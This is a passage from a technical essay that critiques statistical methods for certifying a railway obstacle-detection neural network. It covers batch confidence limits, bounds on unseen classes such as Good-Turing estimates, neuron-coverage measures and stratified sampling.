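| Five batches, with the low s of the Bremen simulation | 450,000 | 0.08 |
| Five batches, with the expected s | 450,000 | 0.15 |
| Seven batches, with the expected s | 600,000 | 0.09 |
| Exact binomial limit on the same five batches | 450,000 | 0.07 |

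Even with its lucky s, the Bremen campaign would have done better to add up the errors and apply the exact formula.

A tester could reduce the margin by using many small batches. With fifty batches of 9,000 images, t falls to about 3.27 and the margin is nearly as small as the binomial one. But a batch of 9,000 images would miss about 111 of the 330 classes. The coverage rule requires large batches and a low t requires many of them, so satisfying both takes a large total number of images.

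The black-box and grey-box tests differ more in the number of images they need than the Bremen report's totals of about 370,000 and 450,000 suggest. The black-box test measures misses as a share of obstacle images, while the grey-box test measures them as a share of all images. The grey-box margin of 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to 0.2 points of obstacle images, and the black-box test would need only about 92,000 obstacle images to achieve that margin.

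### A campaign without misses

If none of the five batches contains a miss, p̄ and s are both zero, and so is the upper confidence limit at any confidence level. The tester would then be claiming, with 99.9% confidence, that the network never misses an obstacle.

The coverage rule usually prevents a limit of zero. If the training images contained even one class of misses, every batch must include an image from that class and therefore contains a miss. A limit of zero can occur only if the tester starts with no known class of misses. This could easily happen with a network that had memorised its training images, especially if the validation set is small.

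If a network misses one image in 90,000, five batches of 90,000 images will contain no misses in 0.67% of campaigns, and the limit will be wrong in every such campaign. This is nearly seven times the accepted risk of 0.1%. For a still better network, the limit is wrong more often. The exact binomial limit after 450,000 images without a miss is 0.0015%, or about one in 65,000. This limit is correct in this case and low enough for any purpose in the Bremen example.

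At a miss rate of 2% none of this matters, since each batch then contains about 1,800 misses.

### Enlarging the batches

When a batch fails to hit a class, the tester enlarges the batches and regroups the images. Peleska and colleagues point out that the tests already run remain valid, because the network's output for an image is the same in any batch. However, the limit also depends on w, q and s, which now depend on the test results.

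By itself, requiring each batch to be complete slightly raises the expected number of misses, because a batch with few misses is more likely to lack one of the classes. For a batch of 90,000, the expected number rises from 1,800 to about 1,800.03. This bias is conservative and negligible.

Regrouping can have a much larger effect. Suppose the tester starts with five batches of 52,617 images, finds one incomplete (which is very likely), and moves to batches of 90,000. The 263,085 images already tested fill only two of the new batches. With two batches, t is 318 and the limit would be about 12%, so the tester has to draw another 186,915 images to get back to five. The size of the campaign then depends on its results, so nobody can state it in advance.

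The same images can also be regrouped in many ways, and each gives a different s. A tester who reshuffled 450,000 images a hundred times and reported the lowest limit would be wrong in roughly 5% of campaigns instead of 0.1%. An honest tester could make a similar mistake by trying a few groupings until every batch is complete and choosing the one that looks tidiest. Writing down a rule before the test, such as "fill the batches in the order in which the images were drawn", would prevent this.

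A worse practical problem is that the tester may never be able to stop enlarging the batch. A class that exists only because of the order of the images may contain one training image and almost nothing else. If a random image falls into that class once in ten million draws, a batch needs 46 million images to include one from it with 99% probability. The procedure has no rule for when to stop trying to cover a class. The tester would have to merge the class with a neighbour by finding a path with a bend, or declare it too rare to matter, which needs a separate statistical argument.

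### Pooling the images

Nearly all of these difficulties disappear if the tester separates the limit from the coverage check. The tester fixes the number of images before the campaign and calculates the exact binomial limit from the total number of misses, without batches. The limit is never zero, reshuffling the images can't improve it, and it is valid however many images of each class appear, because a missed obstacle counts as an error whatever its class.

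The tester can then check separately which classes the images hit. In the railway example, this needs no extra images. A plain test with 195,000 random images hits each class about 24 times on average, and the chance that it leaves any of the 330 classes unhit is about two in a hundred million. The black-box sample that Peleska and colleagues distrust for its lack of coverage would thus have covered all their missed-obstacle classes. It could not cover the false-alarm classes if the tester drew only images with obstacles. Requiring *each batch* to be complete adds only repetition, and nothing in the method justifies hitting a class in five separate groups of images rather than simply five times.

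If a class remains unhit, the tester may want to draw more images. The limit stays valid only if the plan allows for this from the start. A simple way is to permit one extension of a fixed size and split α equally between the two possible end points, so that each uses a confidence level of 99.95% instead of 99.9%. The risk that either limit is wrong is then at most 0.1%. This widens the margin by about 6%, far less than the batches do.

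The exact binomial limit requires independent images, so the batch method has an advantage when images are correlated. Suppose the 450,000 images are frames from 4,500 recordings, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between the results within a recording. The binomial limit on the pooled frames is still 2.07%, which is much too low. If the tester keeps each recording within one batch, the batch rates vary about seven times as much as they would with independent images, so s increases and the t limit rises to about 3.1%. The t limit accounts for this clustering even if nobody has measured it, which is useful to an assessor, who may doubt the tester's claim that the images are independent.

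The tester can get a lower limit by treating each recording as a separate batch and calculating s from 4,500 error rates instead of five. The factor t is then almost the same as for the normal distribution, and the limit falls to about 2.5%, close to the exact binomial result for the effective sample size of about 8,900 images. This works only if the tester checks coverage on the whole collection, because a single recording of 100 frames cannot cover 330 classes.

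## Bounding the probability of a class that was never seen

A test campaign can include many images from every known class and still miss an unknown one. For example, the network might overlook fallen overhead wires, and no such wire might have appeared in any training, validation or test image. The tester can't measure how the network handles an unknown class, but can put an upper bound on the unseen-class probability, p_new, which is the probability that a randomly drawn image belongs to a class not yet identified.

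### An imaginary class

The Bremen team took its first method from road traffic. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, wanted to know when developers of automated cars can stop collecting driving data. They sort recorded drives into scenario types, such as "lane change" or "emergency braking", and ask whether real traffic contains a type that the recordings lack:

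1. Estimate the probability of each known type from its share of the recorded scenarios.
2. Add an imaginary type with a chosen probability p_new, and multiply the other probabilities by 1 − p_new so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one. Repeat this at least a thousand times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, that was enough in 99% of the simulations.
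5. Stop collecting if the real data contain more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up.

One of their invented examples has 45 known types of motorway scenario. With p_new = 0.0001, the required number of scenarios, S, is 46,561. Since the example contains 50,000 recorded scenarios, they conclude with 99% confidence that no undiscovered type has a probability of 0.0001 or more. Excluding a type ten times rarer would require 512,982 scenarios, so collection would have to continue.

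The simulation is hardly necessary here. A type with probability 0.0001 goes unseen in S draws with probability (1 − 0.0001)^S, which falls to 1% at about 46,050 draws. The known types are so common that they have almost no effect, and Hauer and colleagues noticed that 15 and 45 types give nearly the same S. For the rarer type, with probability 0.00001, the formula gives about 460,500. Two of their four examples agree with this figure, but the two motorway examples are 11% higher, a difference far larger than the scatter between simulation runs. The discrepancy looks like a rounding error in the probabilities.

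The simulation gives a much larger S when some known types are rarer than the imaginary one. In a city example with known types as rare as 0.0001, S for p_new = 0.001 is 62,250 instead of about 4,600, because the simulation keeps sampling until it has also drawn the rare types that the data already contain.

Gleirscher and colleagues adapt the method to obstacle images. Their imaginary class has probability p_u and consists of obstacle images that the network classifies as "no obstacle". They rescale the known classes by 1 − p_u, calculate how many test runs would almost certainly include an image from the imaginary class, and extend the campaign to that number. If no such image appears, they conclude that the original set of classes "is complete".

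But this early version has no classes of misses, so a single miss reveals the imaginary class. The test is therefore an ordinary test that allows no errors, and p_u equals the miss probability p. Gleirscher and colleagues don't expect today's networks to miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and a network with that miss rate would almost certainly fail the test within 300 images.

The December 2023 report fixes this by giving the misses their own classes, so the imaginary class represents only a kind of miss not yet found. It also drops the extended runs. Peleska and colleagues simulate the five batches of 90,000 images already planned, with the imaginary class added. At p_u = 0.0001, slightly below the 0.00012 probability of each known class of misses, every simulated batch contains the imaginary class. They then lower p_u until one of the five batches lacks the imaginary class, which happens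 at 0.00001, and conclude that an unknown class can't be more likely than that.

This simulates the wrong event, because it stops as soon as one batch lacks the unknown class, whereas the real campaign has found no image of that class in any batch. At p_u = 0.00001, a single batch lacks the class 41% of the time, and all five lack it 1.1% of the time. The campaign therefore excludes a class of this size with 98.9% confidence, not the 99.9% that the team requires elsewhere. At 99.9% confidence, the upper limit on p_u is 0.0000154. The published value also depends on the step size. If the team had halved p_u each time instead of dividing it by ten, the simulation would have stopped at 0.000025 or earlier nearly half the time.

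The difference between 0.00001 and 0.0000154 is too small to affect the train. Still, the correct number takes one line of arithmetic.

### A list fixed before the test

Suppose the tester finishes the list of classes before drawing the first test image. Each test image then either belongs to a class on the list or doesn't, and the calculation is the same as for a test without errors, with "new class" in place of "error". If none of n independent images falls outside the list, the limit is

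p_new ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For n = 600,000, the size of the seven-batch campaign, and α = 0.001, this gives a limit of 0.0000115, or about one image in 87,000. The limit applies to the combined probability of all unseen classes, however many there are. The tester doesn't need to know the probabilities of the known classes.

If a few images fall outside the list, the tester can put their number into the exact binomial formula. With three such images in 600,000, the limit rises to 0.0000218. The tester must not add each new class to the list and restart the count until a long enough run contains no images outside it, because every restart gives an incomplete list another chance to pass.

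### Classes discovered during the test

The Bremen procedure adds new classes to the list as they appear, so by the end the list includes the class of every test image. The number of test images outside the list is then always zero, so it gives no information about p_new. The tester needs another way to estimate p_new.

Alan Turing faced the same problem in the Second World War. Operators of the German navy's Enigma cipher machine picked three-letter sequences from a book, and they picked some entries more often than others. Turing wanted to know how likely the next entry was to be one already used. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of p_new is the fraction of sampled items whose class appears exactly once in the sample.

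For example, a tester draws ten images and sorts them into classes A, A, B, A, C, A, B, A, D and A. Classes C and D each appear once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20%. This is reasonable because if each image is left out in turn, its class is missing from the other nine in two of the ten cases, when the image is the one from C or the one from D.

A class with probability p is absent from n images with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected value of p_new is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all classes. The class appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing this by n and summing over all classes gives the expected value of the estimate, the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The two sums differ by a factor of 1 − p in each term, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

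Statisticians call p_new the missing mass. Unlike the error probability p, it depends on the sample, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) points out. Another tester's images would leave other classes unseen. Software testers use the same estimate. For programs that generate random test inputs, *STADS* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next input will show a behaviour not yet seen.

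An estimate isn't a confidence limit. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, proved one that holds for any set of class probabilities. If G is the Good-Turing estimate, then with confidence 1 − α

p_new ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/α)/n)

Replacing a single image changes G by at most 2/n, which limits how far G can differ from its expected value and contributes one √2. McAllester and Schapire then split the missing mass into a rare part, from classes with a probability of at most 1/n, and a common part, from the remaining classes. The rare part contributes the other √2 by the same argument, and the common part contributes √3 by a longer one. Each of the three limits may fail with probability α/3, which is why the logarithm contains a 3.

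This generality makes the bound loose. Suppose 12 classes appear exactly once among 600,000 images. The estimate is 12/600,000, or 0.002%, but the limit at 99.9% confidence is 1.67%, almost as large as the 2% miss rate in the Bremen example. Reducing the margin between the estimate and the limit to 0.1 percentage points would take about 167 million images. For the ten images in the small example, the limit is over 400%.

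Later work improved the constants. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) quotes a bound under which the missing mass exceeds its expected value by √(ln(1/α)/n) or more with probability at most α. Combining this with McAllester and Schapire's limit for G lowers the result from 1.67% to 0.86%, which is still hundreds of times the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in relative error for every distribution, so a better estimator could not guarantee a small relative error either.

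A tester can get a lower limit by dividing the images into two groups before the test. The tester uses the first 300,000 images to complete the list of classes and the other 300,000 to test it. If ten images in the second group belong to classes that are not on the list, the exact binomial limit on the missing mass is 0.008%. This limit also applies to the list after all 600,000 images, because adding classes can only reduce the missing mass.

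| Result of a campaign with 600,000 images | Limit on p_new at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| List fixed beforehand, no image outside it | 0.0012% |
| List fixed beforehand, three images outside it | 0.0022% |
| List fixed after 300,000 images, ten of the rest outside it | 0.0080% |
| List built from all images, 12 classes seen once, improved constants | 0.86% |
| The same, by McAllester and Schapire's formula | 1.67% |

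The Good-Turing estimate is still useful as a warning, and a tester can narrow it to the dangerous classes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a version that counts only "interesting" items. If 7 of the 12 classes seen once are missed obstacles, the chance that the next image is a missed obstacle of an unseen class is about 7/600,000, or 0.0012%.

Counting video frames individually can make the estimate too low. If a rare obstacle appears in 90 frames of a single recording and nowhere else, its class has a count of 90. A data set of only such recordings has no class with a count of one, so the estimate is zero even if every new recording would bring a new class. The tester should instead count the classes that appear in exactly one *recording*. If there are five such classes in 1,000 recordings, the next recording will contain about 0.005 new classes on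 average.

Algorithm 1 can create superfluous classes, which cause the opposite error. Many of them will contain only one image, and this raises the estimate.

### Whether the list is complete

Gleirscher and colleagues call the set of classes complete if the extended runs reveal no new one. Their calculation rules out only unseen classes with a probability of at least p_u, and they don't say how small p_u should be. The December report is more careful and calls the tests complete if any class still unknown would have to be about ten times rarer than the rarest known class of misses. It argues that the risk from such a class is negligible.

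That argument works for one unseen class, but there may be many. Suppose 20,000 kinds of image each have a probability of one in a million, and so together make up 2% of all images. A campaign of 600,000 images would miss about 11,000 of these classes. Each is too rare to matter on its own, but together the missed classes account for 1.1% of images, more than half the miss rate in the Bremen example. The Good-Turing estimate would show this, because about 6,600 classes would appear exactly once, and 6,600/600,000 is 1.1%. A list of classes fixed beforehand would also show the problem, because thousands of images would fall outside it.

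Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, distinguish the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything unseen, from the "maximum unseen probability", which is the probability of the most common unseen category. They work with data that record which categories are present in each sampling unit, which would suit recordings of a railway line. For M possible categories and n units, a simple limit on the maximum is ln(M/α)/n. This is the rule for a test without errors, with α divided among the M categories. Colombi and colleagues warn that the limit fails too often if M counts only the categories still unseen at the end, because which categories remain unseen depends on the same data.

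The number of equivalence classes is unknown, but if every image belongs to exactly one class, at most 1/ε classes can have a probability of ε or more. The chance that a campaign of n images misses at least one of them is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n/ε. Setting this bound to α = 0.001 with n = 600,000 gives ε = 0.000029. With 99.9% confidence, then, no class more common than one image in about 35,000 is missing from the list. This holds even if the list grew during the test, provided that the classes themselves do not depend on the order of the images. It is a much weaker claim than completeness, because rarer classes may still be missing.

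Hauer and colleagues write that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenario types found in the mountains. Likewise, a kind of obstacle that is absent from Gleirscher and colleagues' database can't appear in the runs, however long they are. If the tester stages ten types of obstacle, the limit on p_new doesn't cover an eleventh. It also doesn't cover objects that first appear on the railway after the test.

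A new kind of obstacle need not form a new class, either. If the tester labels every unusual object "other", the first miss of a sofa could fall into the same class as earlier misses of a fallen wire, just as seven different digits shared a class in the digit experiment.

### Adding p_new to the error probability

Peleska and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous error by adding up the probabilities of all known classes of misses and then adding p_new. They assume, to be safe, that the network misses the obstacle in every image from an unknown class. (They describe p_new both as the probability that an image falls into an unknown class and as the probability that such a class exists. Only the first of these belongs in the sum.)

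A separate term for unseen classes is unnecessary when the test images are a labelled random sample from the intended use. The tester then counts every miss, whatever its class, so the binomial limit on p already includes misses from classes that nobody has seen. Classes that never appeared add nothing to the count, but the rare classes that did appear are overrepresented, which makes up for them. For example, a class of misses with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 images. If it appears once, it adds one in 100,000 to the measured miss rate, ten times its true probability. Averaged over many campaigns, its contribution equals that probability.

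The sum is conservative, and how conservative depends on how the tester calculated p_new. With 2% misses among 600,000 images, the exact binomial limit is 2.06%. Adding 0.0012% from a list fixed beforehand makes no practical difference. Adding McAllester and Schapire's 1.67% raises the result to 3.7%, and a good network could fail its assessment because of an unnecessary term. Either limit can also be wrong, so if each has 99.9% confidence, the tester can claim only 99.8% confidence for the sum.

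If the campaign finds no misses, any later miss would belong to an unseen class, so p can't be larger than p_new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this reasoning to treat the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. But the estimate can be too low, and the exact limit for a test without errors is just as easy to calculate and comes with a stated confidence.

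The tester must add p_new if the error estimate comes only from known classes. For example, the tester might stage a fixed number of images for each class, measure the miss rate in each, and weight the results by how common the classes are. An unknown class would have no images in the test and no weight in the result. The tester would need a separate random sample to bound p_new, and would have to count every image from an unknown class as a miss.

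## Whether covering the classes means the network has been covered

The limits on p and p_new both come from counting images. Peleska and colleagues also want to show that the tests have covered the network's neurons and the mappings between its layers, and they call their grey-box approach "essential" for justifying that claim.

### The case for looking inside

Developers of ordinary safety-critical software measure which statements and branches their tests have run. If a braking program has a separate branch for wet rails and no test has run it, a thousand passed tests are no evidence about that branch.

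Peleska and colleagues see the same gap in a black-box test of a network. A tester might choose images of a person, a cow and a fallen tree as obstacles because they look varied to a human. But the network may treat the cow and the tree alike because both are dark and low, and may treat people in red coats differently from people in grey ones. The tester would then test one part of the network twice and another part not at all, and the error count wouldn't show it. Requiring at least one test image in every equivalence class is meant to rule this out.

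The argument is most convincing when the tester has no true random sample. This is likely on the railway, where people have to stage most obstacle images or make them by altering other images. The tester then can't defend the test by citing random sampling, so an assessor would welcome other evidence that the images are varied enough.

### What a random sample already covers

If the images are drawn independently at random, the binomial limit is valid for any classifier, including a person who labels the images.

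A part of the network that is rarely active in the intended use can't add much to the error probability. Suppose a faulty neuron is active in one image in a million and causes an error every time. A test with 195,000 random images will miss this fault 82% of the time, but the fault adds only 0.0001 percentage points to p, far less than the test's margin of 0.1 points.

A random sample also limits how often an untested part of the network can matter. If a particular neuron stays inactive in all 195,000 images, the rule for a test without errors gives 99.9% confidence that it is active in fewer than one image in 28,000. To make a claim like this for all 128 units in the digit network's hidden dense layer at once, the tester divides α by 128, which raises the limit to about one image in 16,600. Random testing covers each part of the network roughly in proportion to its use, as is required for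 limiting an average error probability.

The binomial limit is justified only if the images are a random sample, and covering every class doesn't make them one. Images taken only in sunshine may include every known class and still give the wrong miss rate for fog. The list of classes comes from the training and validation images, so if those also show only sunshine, the list can look complete but lack every class that appears only in fog.

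### What hitting a class shows about the neurons

Hitting every class doesn't guarantee that the test has activated every neuron. The two-pixel network that reports an obstacle when either pixel is brighter than 0.6 can do this with two hidden units, ReLU(x − 0.6) and ReLU(y − 0.6). If all its answers are correct, it has one class for "obstacle" and one for "no obstacle". The images (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) hit both classes, but neither image activates the second hidden unit.

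Suppose training had mistakenly set that unit to ReLU(y − 0.95). The network would miss the obstacle at (0.1, 0.9). This miss would belong to a separate class, but a tester with no image from that region wouldn't know the class exists, and the two tests would still appear to cover everything.

In the digit experiment, at most 17 well-chosen images would cover every class, including the error classes, but that is too few to thoroughly test a network with 25,742 weights and constants. A batch of 90,000 random images exercises the network far better because it is large and random, not because it covers every class. Peleska and colleagues assume a link between classes and neurons without proving or measuring it.

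### Measures that count neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage to measure internal coverage directly. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test image. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes this measure as the counterpart of statement coverage in ordinary software. Counting lines of code would be pointless for a network, because practically every image runs the same lines. Neuron coverage does vary, and the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three digit networks in *DeepXplore*.

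A neuron counts as covered after a single strong response, regardless of how it behaves at other output levels. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes several finer measures. *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests hit. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the expected range.

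Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage. If a program brakes when the speed is above 120 km/h or the signal is red, this rule requires tests in which each condition changes the decision by itself. In the network version called Sign-Sign coverage, the conditions are neurons in one layer and the decisions are neurons in the next. To cover a pair, the tester needs two images between which the condition neuron and the decision neuron both switch on or off, but no other neuron in the condition neuron's layer does. Two random photographs will almost never leave all those other neurons unswitched, so testers have to search for suitable images.

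Surprise adequacy uses a network's neuron outputs to measure how unusual an image is for that network. One version takes the distance from the test image to the nearest training image with the same label, and divides it by the distance from that training image to the nearest one with a different label. If the distances are 2 and 8, the surprise is 0.25. A high value suggests that the image lies near a boundary between labels or far from the training data. Surprise coverage splits the range of values into intervals and counts how many contain the value of at least one test image.

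These measures set very different amounts of work. For the digit network from the Bremen report, the numbers are:

| Measure | What the tests have to hit | Number in the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen classes | Connected sets of images with the same outcome | 9 to 17, including errors |
| Neuron coverage, hidden dense layer | Neurons | 128 |
| Surprise coverage | Intervals of surprise | Chosen by the tester, for example 1,000 |
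| Sign-Sign coverage, dense layers | Pairs of neurons in successive layers | 25,600 |
| k-multisection coverage, hidden dense layer, k = 1,000 | Sections of output ranges | 128,000 |
| Activation patterns, hidden dense layer | Combinations of neurons that are on or off | Up to 2¹²⁸ |

Most coverage measures depend on a setting such as the threshold, k or the number of intervals, and a tester can raise the reported coverage by choosing a value that is easier to satisfy.

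Neural Coverage, a measure published in 2023, avoids such settings. It adds up how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that it therefore lacks properties that a coverage measure needs. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set has less coverage. To prevent this, the inventors ignore any image that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the images. With the ±5 images first, the same four images give 62.5 instead of 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

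### Why nobody can cover the finest partition

The last row of the table is the finest of these partitions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given image, and the image's activation pattern records which units are on. As long as the pattern stays the same (and max pooling keeps selecting the same pixels), every score before softmax is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The set of images with one pattern is called a linear region, and Nandakumar, Tagade and Liu (2023), in *Why do CNNs excel at feature extraction?*, note that a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. Within a region, the network calculates the scores in the same way for every image, so regions are closer than the Bremen classes to what a software tester means by an equivalence class.

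There are far too many of them. Take a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, in which unit i calculates ReLU(pixel i − 0.5). Each unit is on if its pixel is bright and off if it is dark. The tester can set the 20 pixels independently, so every combination is possible:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns

This tiny network has more than twice as many patterns as the Bremen campaign has images. A network with 128 such units has 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion images a second, covering each pattern once would take about 10²² years.

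The true number for the digit network is probably smaller, because its units share inputs and some combinations may be impossible. The problem is worse for larger networks, though. Nandakumar and colleagues cite results showing that deep fully connected networks can have exponentially more linear regions than shallow ones.

A tester could reasonably ignore most of these patterns, because they belong to images that look like noise. But restricting the list to patterns that occur in real photographs may not help. If nearly every photograph has its own pattern, nearly every pattern in the test appears once. The Good-Turing estimate of p_new is then close to 100%, and adding it to the miss rate gives a limit too high to be useful.

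In any partition with large classes, a few images can hit every class, but the members of a class may have little in common. Making the classes small enough for one member to represent the rest creates too many for any test campaign to hit. The Bremen classes are at the coarse end of this range. Neuron coverage and similar measures lie between the two extremes, so it matters whether they are related to errors.

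### Whether coverage predicts errors

Many researchers have tested this, mostly in a similar way. They build many test sets, measure the coverage of each, and check whether the sets with higher coverage also contain more errors. The sets must be the same size, because a larger set tends to have both more coverage and more errors even if the two are unrelated. The errors they count are often adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network.

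*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small experiment of this kind on Sign-Sign coverage. It used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and a network trained on small colour photographs. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, where 1 would mean that both rank the sets in the same order and −1 that they rank them in opposite orders. Sets with more adversarial images therefore tended to have lower coverage.

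*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks rather than test sets, measuring the coverage that the original test set achieved on each network and how well the network resisted small changes to its inputs. On the handwritten digits, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with robustness, and the other coverage measures had no significant correlation with it. The coverage measures did correlate with each other, so they seem to measure some property other than robustness.

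Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tried to raise neuron coverage on purpose. They added a term that rewards varied neuron activity to existing methods for generating adversarial images. The resulting test sets found fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular labels. In the same year Yan, Tao and colleagues published *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. According to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, that study showed that coverage-driven methods are worse than gradient-based ones at uncovering defects and at making a network more robust. (A gradient-based method calculates which pixel changes increase the network's error fastest.)

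Yang and colleagues' results also give some support to coverage-driven methods. Retraining a network on images from gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found. This held even when the coverage-driven methods were limited to differentiable changes, the kind that gradient-based methods can handle. The two approaches therefore seem to find different defects, so a tester who used only the stronger one would miss some.

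Surprise coverage has the best record of the coverage measures, but the evidence is mixed. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) counted 19 empirical studies of coverage up to May 2025. One of the studies they summarise used test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial images, and found that surprise coverage rose with error detection while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Another found that surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than neuron-based measures did. However, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found no significant correlation between distance-based surprise coverage and the number of faults on any of its data sets and networks, and concluded that coverage measures are not a good indicator of fault detection.

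For obstacle detection, the results on natural images matter most, because obstacles such as fallen trees are not expected to be adversarial. According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs, and attributed the apparent success of high-coverage test sets largely to the adversarial methods that produced the images. Guo and colleagues also describe a study by Zhou and colleagues, who avoided the need for labels by checking whether a network's answers stay consistent when an image changes in a harmless way. Some coverage measures correlated with the rate of inconsistent answers, but the correlation was not robust across test set sizes.

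Kim and colleagues object that coverage was never the same as the ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less of the program than a broad set of tests that all pass. A low correlation between coverage and fault detection therefore doesn't prove that coverage is useless, because the purpose of coverage is to show which parts nobody has tested.

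That defence is fair, but it doesn't help the Bremen argument much. An assessor wants to know whether a test that hits every class deserves more trust than a random test of the same size that misses a few. If coverage has little to do with errors, it is hard to see why the first test should. These experiments did not use the Bremen classes, and Peleska and colleagues did not run a comparable experiment. Running one with the digit network would take little effort. A tester could draw many sets of equal size from a large pool of digits, calculate a limit from each, and check whether the sets that hit more classes give limits that hold more often.

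### Dividing images by what they show

A tester can also ignore the neurons and divide the images by content, such as weather, distance and type of obstacle. People understand these groups without knowing anything about the network, and the groups stay the same when engineers train a new network. They also match the terms used to define an operational design domain.

Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes such a test with a driving simulator. The team trained a network to mark pedestrians in street scenes, then varied one property at a time. They scored each result by dividing the area where the network's outline and the true outline overlap by the total area the two cover. When they moved a pedestrian around the same scene, the network did better at short distances, as expected, but its scores also differed between left and right. Averaging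 over all positions would have hidden this difference, which shows that something other than distance also mattered.

The team warns that a poor result for one property may come from a combination of properties, such as location, contrast and occlusion. The number of combinations grows quickly, so testing them takes many images. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light, five distances and ten obstacle types make 600 combinations. If 195,000 obstacle images were spread evenly, each combination would get 325. Even if the true miss rate were 2% in every combination, about nine of the 600 would show at least twice that rate by chance. The tester therefore has to confirm each apparent weak spot with new images before anyone tries to fix it.

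*Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) uses an optimisation program to search for chains of image changes, such as rain, fog, blur and noise, that make a network fail, instead of testing every combination. The network marks railway tracks in images. The study found that particular combinations caused failures on particular clusters of images. This is more useful to an engineer than an overall error rate because it indicates which images to collect for retraining. But the program searches for failures instead of drawing images at random, so the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of p.

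One weakness of groups based on content, as the Bremen team rightly points out, is that people choose them. If the network is sensitive to something nobody thought of, such as the shape of a shadow, no group will isolate it. Input Domain Coverage, an approach Kim and colleagues describe, instead uses a second network that learns to compress images into a short list of features, and the tests have to cover combinations of those features. Kim and colleagues report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection, and the method uses no information from inside the network under test.

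### What class coverage can add

Class coverage is still useful if the limit on p comes from a separate random sample, mainly because it gives information about rare kinds of failure. With 195,000 images and a miss rate of 2%, the binomial calculation reduces about 3,900 misses to one number. Sorting those misses into the 165 classes of the railway example would show whether a few classes account for most of them and which classes appear among them only once or twice.

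The classes could also help engineers find causes by letting them start with one image from each of the 165 classes instead of all 3,900 images. This works only if misses in the same class tend to share a cause. Nobody has checked this, and the class of seven different digits gives some reason to doubt it. Engineers should therefore look at several images from each large class, not just the one that started it.

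An assessor can inspect and dispute a list of classes more easily than a single percentage. The assessor might pick a scene that worries the railway company, such as a person lying between the rails at dusk, and ask which class it falls into and how many test images that class contains. If the scene fits none of the listed classes, the list is incomplete. For neuron coverage, the answer would be something like "neuron 57 was active", which means little. Groups based on content are even easier to discuss, so it makes sense to base the coverage argument mainly on them and to use the Bremen classes to look for kinds of miss that the groups don't capture.

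Peleska and colleagues advise checking the network for adversarial examples before starting the expensive statistical campaign, using the coverage-based test by Sun and colleagues, which relies on one of the neuron-based measures. This is sensible because if the campaign reveals too many misses, the engineers have to retrain the network and run the whole campaign again. Finding such defects early can avoid that repetition.

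## Getting the same bound from fewer labelled images

If a classifier has a 2% error rate, about 49 of every 50 labels in a random test only confirm a correct answer. A tester who has a rough idea of which images the classifier gets wrong can label more of those, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If this is done well, it gives the same margin of error with far fewer labels.

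### Dividing the images into groups

In stratified sampling, the tester sorts the images into groups before labelling any of them. Group h makes up a share W_h of the images in the intended use. The tester labels n_h random images from it, measures an error rate p̂_h, and adds up the weighted rates:

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

The samples from different groups are independent, so their variances add:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

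One more label in group h lowers this variance by about W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². The best allocation makes this reduction equal in every group, since otherwise moving a label to a group with a larger reduction would lower the variance further. The reductions are equal when n_h is proportional to W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)), which is called Neyman allocation. With n labels in total, the variance is then (Σ W_h √(p_h(1 − p_h)))²/n.

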